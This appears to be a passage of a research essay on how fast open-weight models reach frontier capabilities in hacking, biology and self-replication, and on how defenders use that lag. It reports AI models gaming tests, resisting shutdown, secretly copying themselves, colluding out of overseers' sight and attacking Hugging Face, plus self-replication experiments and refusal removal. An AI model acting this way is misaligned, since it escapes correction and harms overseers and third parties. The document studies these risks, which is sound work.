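Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights came out after the two weeks of safety tests, which puts the release at about August 28.

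Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days (4.7 months) before that date and 129 days before Z.ai's own announcement. The diffusion lag is somewhat longer, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reports that Z.ai built the successor to GLM-5.2 by further training the same base model in longer and more varied task environments. Z.ai announced the successor 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2 on June 16. The announcement's title called the new skills "emergent", but Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws.

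Regulators enforcing a compute cap would have missed the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 if they looked only for large pretraining runs, because there was no new one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits further training of existing models, but whether that would have stopped Z.ai depends on how much computation the extra training took.

### Finding flaws

GLM-5.3 may well be as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but nobody has compared them directly on a good test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. CNA noted that nobody had independently verified these results.

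Even if the scores are right, CyberGym doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws on its own. For each of 1,507 past flaws, the model gets a description and has to make the program crash. Epoch AI also suspects that the leading models have nearly reached the maximum score, in which case a difference of 0.7 points would mean little. Most crashes also don't reveal new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

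Z.ai also claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them serious. Like the companies in Project Glasswing, it might have found many of these flaws with an older model if it had spent enough money.

Irregular's test with planted flaws is also hard to interpret, because remembered code contributed to most of GLM-5.3's successes. According to Help Net Security, memory gave the model an early clue in some runs and confirmed what it had already found in others. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. Memory helps less with real flaws, which are usually in the original too, so the test probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 would find them.

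Irregular's instructions had not forbidden using remembered code, but its instructions for separate tests did. GLM-5.3 still repeatedly reproduced such code word for word in those tests and got the right answers with it. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking the rules. This is a good reason not to let the model work unsupervised, but it would matter little to a criminal.

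Two other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 doesn't depend on memory alone. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one session with Anthropic's researchers, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, which it couldn't have learned from published reports.

In November, the Israeli company A Security published a test of how well AI models find flaws planted in web applications. The company built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93% of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models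 from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better than GLM-5.3, but the test did not include Mythos.

### Building exploits

On exploits, which were Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, the answer depends on the test.

| Test | Who ran it | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | Average score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | Attempts with a full exploit | 12% (50 of 410) | 14% (56 of 410, Mythos Preview) |
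| Anthropic's internal test | Anthropic | Tasks with full control of the program | 4% | 6% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI for GLM-5.3, the benchmark's authors for Mythos | Flaws with a working exploit | 9.4% | 17.5% (Mythos Preview) |

Anthropic published its results on September 29. The difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so the two models were about equal on this measure. In May, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview was the only tested model that could reliably break out of V8's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from affecting the rest of the browser. Less than four months later, Z.ai published a model that could build full exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

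Anthropic's internal test used 100 randomly selected tasks, so the difference between four and six successes also means little. However, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of them, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. DeepSeek's model could therefore come first at finding web flaws in one test and fail completely at building a different kind of exploit in another. GLM-5.3 was the only open-weight model known to have reached this level.

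GLM-5.3 looks weaker in Z.ai's own figures than in Anthropic's. It is 24 points behind Mythos 5 in the former and almost level with Mythos Preview in the latter, which is odd because Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. This may be partly because Z.ai seems to have reported the average score, while Anthropic counted only full exploits. If GLM-5.3 gets stuck early on many flaws but finishes the ones it gets far with, it would trail the Mythos models by more on average score than on full exploits. The companies may also have given the models different tools and budgets.

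In another test by Z.ai, the models had a fixed amount of time to complete attack-development tasks. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had completed 105 and Mythos 5 had completed 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 gained 25 tasks in the extra four hours and Mythos 5 gained 66. This fits the wider pattern of open models falling further behind when the work takes longer.

CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.3 comes from an assessment published on September 17, which combined four benchmarks. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* reports GLM-5.3's results on three of them. The model solved 40.4% of the tasks in SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% in ExploitGym and 7.7% in OSS-Fuzz.

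ExploitGym is the most useful for comparison because its 898 real flaws come from ordinary programs and the core of the Linux operating system as well as V8. According to the paper *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. GLM-5.3's score of 9.4% would mean about 84 exploits on the full set, just over half of Mythos Preview's total. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have used different settings or only some of the flaws, but it suggests that GLM-5.3's near-equality on V8 doesn't extend to all software.

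Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory safety tests for open models, so it benefits if governments see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But it also has little commercial reason to report that a free model nearly equals its own restricted one. The counts are probably accurate, and CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. But Anthropic chose which comparisons to make, and the closest ones in the table are with its own models. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed.

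### Completing an attack

GLM-5.3 is further behind Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, controlled remote desktops, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

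Leading closed models do much better. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result, 12 out of 12. The scenarios were not identical, and GLM-5.3 would not be expected to match the models that produced these results.

Mythos Preview is the fairer comparison for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios, so it completed at most about 23% of its runs, assuming each scenario got the same number. It was therefore probably worse than Mythos Preview, unless its scenarios were harder. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more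 than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

This weakness offers little protection from a skilled criminal, who can do the other steps themselves and leave the exploit to the model. Anthropic tested something like this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Given public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close enough to Mythos Preview for misuse by people who already know how to hack, even though it can't complete attacks as reliably.

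### What one case shows about later thresholds

GLM-5.3 shows that a trailing company can match a dangerous skill well before it catches up overall. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so closed frontier models would normally have reached its level in November 2026. Followers who stayed four to seven months behind that trend would have matched it between March and June 2027. On the broader index of hacking ability that Barry used, GLM-5.3 was still at a level that closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. But on full exploits for V8, it had caught up with Mythos Preview by the end of August.

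A government that relied on the average lag would therefore have misjudged the lag in the skill that worried Anthropic most. This could easily happen again, because a company can train a model for one particular skill.

However, exploit building is probably unusually easy to train. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise thousands of times without a human judging its attempts. Trailing developers may need much longer than five months to match a skill that can only be checked by growing something in a laboratory.

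A single lag is also very weak evidence about the average. If such lags varied like the waiting times between random events, one observation of 4.7 months would give an 80% interval for the average that runs from two months to almost four years. The case is much better evidence that a short lag is possible than that the next one will be short.

It also depended on Z.ai's decision to publish its weights. If Z.ai had kept them private, attackers in September would have had to use models that scored zero on Anthropic's internal test. Another company might have published a similar model a few months later, but nobody can tell how long that would have taken.

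The case also does not test a cap on frontier development. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but it and its competitors kept building stronger models. Z.ai therefore knew the skill was possible, which it would not have known if the leading developers had stopped before building Mythos Preview.

People also disagree about whether exploit building was the right threshold to watch. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy. An agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than a better exploit builder, by letting one person supervise a team of hacking agents through each stage of an attack. Because GLM-5.2 had open weights, criminals could run such agents privately. If Saxe is right, we had already passed the more important threshold in June, when GLM-5.2 came out, and Anthropic's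 restriction on Mythos Preview guarded a less important one.

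## Open-weight models, biological weapons and self-sustaining agents

Researchers can't let volunteers build a real biological weapon, or release an AI agent to see whether it can sustain itself. The evidence on these two dangers comes from written questions, partial tasks and a few trials with harmless substitutes, so it is much weaker than the evidence on hacking.

### How developers define a dangerous level in biology

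*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance without it. Under OpenAI's safety rules, which use this idea, a model has *High* capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-2 should be harder to reach, because a model can't reach it just by explaining published research.

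By August 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology. It still judged its reasoning model o3 below that level. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, and nobody had shown that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August, Wallace's team there tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing power. First they trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser.

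The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training.

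This is good evidence that one leading open model was below the High level when OpenAI already treated a closed model as High. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese models, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain them in the same way and acknowledge underestimating them.

But the same paper also reports that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training roughly in half and had not cut o4-mini's data in this way. A developer who wants to publish a model that knows little about pathogens will probably have to remove far more biology data.

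### Biology tests of newer open models

The widest recent comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The company tested Beam and 12 other open models on SecureBio's questions. In three of the four tests, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement in a list and no wrong ones, so guessing helps very little.

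| Test | Human expert reference | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| Advanced biology research | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61% |

On the pathogen questions, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts.

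Reflection AI also gave the models two computer tasks related to obtaining DNA. Eleven of the 13 models completed every case of the easier task at least once in three tries. The harder task was to get past the checks that catch dangerous DNA orders, and the best model, Kimi K3, averaged 46%. Nobody placed a real order, so it isn't clear that the models' designs would have worked.

None of this establishes whether an open model has reached High, but there is indirect evidence. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 overall, and GPT-5.2 came out months after ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI was right to treat ChatGPT agent as High, some open models of 2026 probably deserve the same label. The safety non-profit SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.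 On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so there is no official judgement to compare with these findings.

Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds little to what people can already do with other open models. OpenAI gave weight to a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to judge whether one release increases risk, but they can't show when open models as a group cross a fixed threshold. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the combined increase is 30 points.

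Closed models still have one advantage in biology, which is that somebody can monitor how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned the accounts.

Refusals offer little protection in open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In Reflection's test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models refused 36% or less. But people can remove a model's refusals, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered in this way.

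### From test scores to the laboratory

A model that beats virologists on a written test may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal experience eight weeks in a laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease as a stand-in.

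Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit, but also with one large enough to worry most governments.

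Several things could explain why the models did so much better on tests than their users did in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, but the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

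Test scores can also overstate what models can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that training data may have included similar questions, and that some tests on genetic sequences can be solved using simple statistical patterns alone.

When a procedure has many steps, help with some of them can still leave most attempts failing. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and a novice has a 60% chance at each, for an overall chance of 0.6%. A model raises the chance to 95% on the four steps that depend on knowledge but doesn't help with the six that depend on manual skill. The overall chance is then 3.8%. The model looks nearly perfect on a test of the four knowledge steps, yet more than 96% of its users fail to make the weapon. It still makes success about six times as likely, which matters a great deal if many people try and one success is enough.

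The trial is also relevant to open models, even though its participants used closed ones. GLM-5.2 is roughly equal to GPT-5.2, so it is probably at least as capable as any model the participants had, and anyone can run it without filters. The results are a fair guide to what an untrained person could have done with an open model some time ago, but perhaps not to what a practised user could do with the best open models today.

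Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial, the only one in its assessment that involved people. Twenty people without a science education each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus from a past pandemic, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group without AI and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One good plan among ten users is also not very reassuring if thousands of people can download the model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

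### What a self-sustaining agent would need

An agent that nobody controls would have to get computing power, earn or steal the money to pay for it, copy itself to new machines, and avoid shutdown. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, described a threat it called *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to stop them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out that this would be hard to contain because there is no central copy, so people would have to disable every one.

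Most tests have measured these abilities separately. One test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of those families. Air and colleagues report that success rates on self-replication tasks run by Britain's AISI rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

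These numbers make agents look closer to independence than they are, because an agent has to succeed at every part in sequence. But the numbers rose quickly while companies became less strict about replication. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own, but in 2026 it stopped using replication as a threshold for them. OpenAI now studies the ability but doesn't make releases depend on it.

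### Tests of open models that copy themselves

In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of attempts. The main criticism is that they had given the model access to the target machine beforehand. Copying a public model onto a computer you can already log in to is roughly what any user does when installing it, so the result is better evidence that the model can install software than that it can escape.

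Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, did not give their agents that head start. The agents had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, find a password, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and get the copy to answer requests. The table leaves out attempts that the model refused.

| Model that ran the attack | Weights | Successful copies |
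|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. They also used different software, so the comparison between open and closed models is rough. Still, a model small enough to run on a single high-end chip did about as well as one of OpenAI's newest models at the time.

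In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help.

The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a password left where an intruder could find it. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive chips a copy needs. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding one that is also vulnerable.

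An agent could rent chips instead of stealing them. The small Qwen models run on a chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so a copy would have to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day to keep running. Nobody has published a test in which a rogue open model had to pay for its own chips. Reflection has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, with limits on what it can spend. This should eventually provide some evidence about whether a model can earn the money.

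A rogue agent running on an open model can download the model's weights, while one running on a closed model would first have to steal them from a company that guards them. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the weights without any suggestion from the researchers.

### Whether agents would try

An agent that can replicate might never do so unless a person tells it to. Air and colleagues take seriously the possibility that someone would deliberately release such an agent, since criminals and governments already use self-spreading software. The model's own tendency to replicate without instruction would then be irrelevant.

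Without such a person, the evidence is mixed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues with over 100,000 trials of 13 frontier models, in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time. Beam never resisted in Reflection's three shutdown scenarios. But in another scenario, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job, and it started copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone. In its written reasoning, Beam usually acknowledged that this was not allowed.

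Reflection describes Beam's rates of misbehaviour as low, and notes that Beam was trying to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. But all of the violations in this category, about 30% of the runs across three scenarios, came from this one scenario, so Beam must have misbehaved in most of that scenario's runs. Some other models scored zero only because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so more capable open models might behave worse on this test, even if nobody trains them to.

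### What agents did to Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test scored them.

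This incident answers the objection that the laboratory tests have no real defenders, because the agents broke into a real company. They also cooperated on a far larger scale than in Palisade's experiments. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

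But these agents were not self-sustaining. OpenAI was running them, so it could act to contain them once it found out. No developer would be able to switch off a group of agents running on hacked or rented machines. An agent whose only goal is to understand a test does not need to earn money or set up copies elsewhere, so the incident is little evidence about those abilities. It is better evidence that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing for more than a week.

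The incident also complicates the idea that defenders will have the better model. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

### Whether such agents need frontier capability

Copying itself doesn't require a frontier model, at least against easy targets. Staying alive is more like the contests described earlier, because it depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast people remove them. The average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down is

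*R* = *a* × *s* × *d*

where *a* is the number of attempts per day, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the number of days a copy survives. The population grows if *R* is above 1.

Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, which allows 24 to 48 attempts a day, and cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. At that rate, a success rate of 0.2% to 0.4% would be enough for the number of copies to grow. In the laboratory, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of attempts when each agent had to launch the next one itself. But if a copy found only one suitable server a week, *R* would be below 0.1 even with a 6% success rate. People might also notice a stolen chip running at full power sooner than they notice an ordinary intruder.

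So the capability a self-sustaining agent needs to survive may be well below the frontier. It could fall further as small models improve and more servers have suitable chips, but defenders could raise it by using newer models to secure their servers.

Agents that manage to survive would also be far from able to cause a catastrophe. A few thousand copies of a small model that steal computing power and send fraudulent emails would be expensive and unpleasant, but people have lived with self-spreading software for decades. To do much worse, the agents would need far more computing power or a weapon such as a pathogen. An agent built on an open model may soon have enough biological knowledge, if it doesn't already, but it can't do laboratory work itself. It would have to hire or deceive people to do the work that most of the novices in Hong's trial couldn't finish.

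A catastrophe caused by a trailing agent alone therefore seems unlikely for now, but one caused by a skilled person using a trailing model seems considerably more plausible. Two experiments that have not yet been done could change this judgement. The first is a laboratory trial of the best open models of 2026 with people who know how to use them. The second would test whether an open model can find its own targets, cover its own costs and deal with defenders trying to remove it.

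## Using the lag to prepare defences

A trailing model is less useful to attackers if their targets have already strengthened their defences. Toner calls the time available for this an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when bad actors can get it.

The buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag, because people may foresee a capability before any model has it. In its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that researches questions online, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing.

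Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Better forecasts would let defenders start sooner, and companies can improve them by testing how much their models help people with biological tasks. Limited restrictions would delay wide access to a capability. She is happy for companies to keep new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent, but she objects to plans to stop a capability from spreading indefinitely.

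### How long a defence takes

Defenders are ready in time if

*W* + *L* ≥ *B* + *I*

*W* is the warning time defenders get before a frontier model has the capability, *L* is the diffusion lag, *B* is the time to build the defence, and *I* is the time to install it everywhere.

Whether the lag is long enough therefore depends on what people are trying to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is five months, a browser that updates itself can get a fix to its users within a month, a hospital needs a year to update its systems, and a factory owner takes ten years to replace industrial equipment. The table shows how many months each would remain exposed after attackers get the capability.

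| What needs protecting | Months to build and install the defence | Exposed with a 5-month lag | Exposed with a 10-month lag | Exposed with a 5-month lag and a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital system | 12 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Industrial equipment | 120 | 115 | 110 | 103 |

Doubling the lag does not help the browser, removes most of the hospital's exposure and barely helps the factory. Delaying a model's spread is therefore most useful when defences take somewhat longer than the lag to prepare.

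If the factory owner replaces equipment at a steady rate over ten years, only about 4% will be new when the five months end. Ten years may be optimistic, since Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions connected devices that run for 20. Owners of such equipment need a quicker defence than replacing it, such as disconnecting it from the internet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also recommends measures that work even if a fix arrives late, including safer default settings for networks and requiring more than a password to log in.

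### What defenders did after Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing nearly five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

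By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not report how many the partners had fixed, but companies seem to have fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued nearly 1,100 security fixes in November and more than 5,100 so far in 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Not all of that increase is due to Mythos Preview, since other AI tools also find flaws.

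Software companies also began to release fixes more often. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, benefited much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found many more flaws than the maintainers could handle.

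| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May counts of reports and fixes come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The November counts come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, analysed the data for September, about when GLM-5.3 became available. So when the buffer ended, maintainers had fixed only about 400 of the flaws that Anthropic's scan had found.

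Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers fixed about 530, so the number of unfixed reports tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

This calculation probably overstates the problem, because many of the reports are unimportant or wrong. More than 3,200 of them went to maintainers without an outside expert checking them first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

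curl may be an unusually hard case, since so many people and tools had already searched it. When professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's free scanner, only one was invalid, though 11 were duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But even genuine flaws may matter less than Claude estimates. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% such a rating.

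People also disagree about the number of fixes. Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed November ledger, while its dashboard showed 629. Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what its partners achieved.

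A shortage of people to check and fix flaws was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of finding them. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and that some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies using a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Early access to the strongest model therefore helped understaffed projects less than a weaker model helped companies with their own engineers.

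The total number of fixes is also a poor measure of safety. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Defenders who fix those first will probably gain more than defenders who fix 2,000 chosen at random. But they can't wait for a flaw to appear on that list, because different people using AI tools often find the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen this several times and now plans to release fixes more often.

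Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with giving defenders a head start. But after GLM-5.3 was released, defenders had to finish the remaining work while attackers could use a similar model.

### The patch gap

Publishing a fix, or *patch*, can also help attackers find the flaw it corrects, because they can compare the old code with the new. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then easier to attack than before. The *patch gap* is the time between a patch becoming public and users installing it.

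This used to be less of a problem because experts took a long time to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. If most users install a fix within two weeks, an attacker who needs a month is too late to reach them.

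In June, Xiao's team at Anthropic measured how quickly Mythos Preview could turn published security fixes into working exploits. The model received 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and built exploits from eight of them in about 12 hours, finishing the first in under an hour. The fixes had typically been public for 19 days before the corrected version of Firefox came out, and Firefox is one of the fastest programs to update.

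The team also tested the model on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code the model did not have. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

These results cover just one part of an attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the protections of the full browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. The danger also depended on having Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

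*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a study in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 information about upcoming Firefox fixes. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26.

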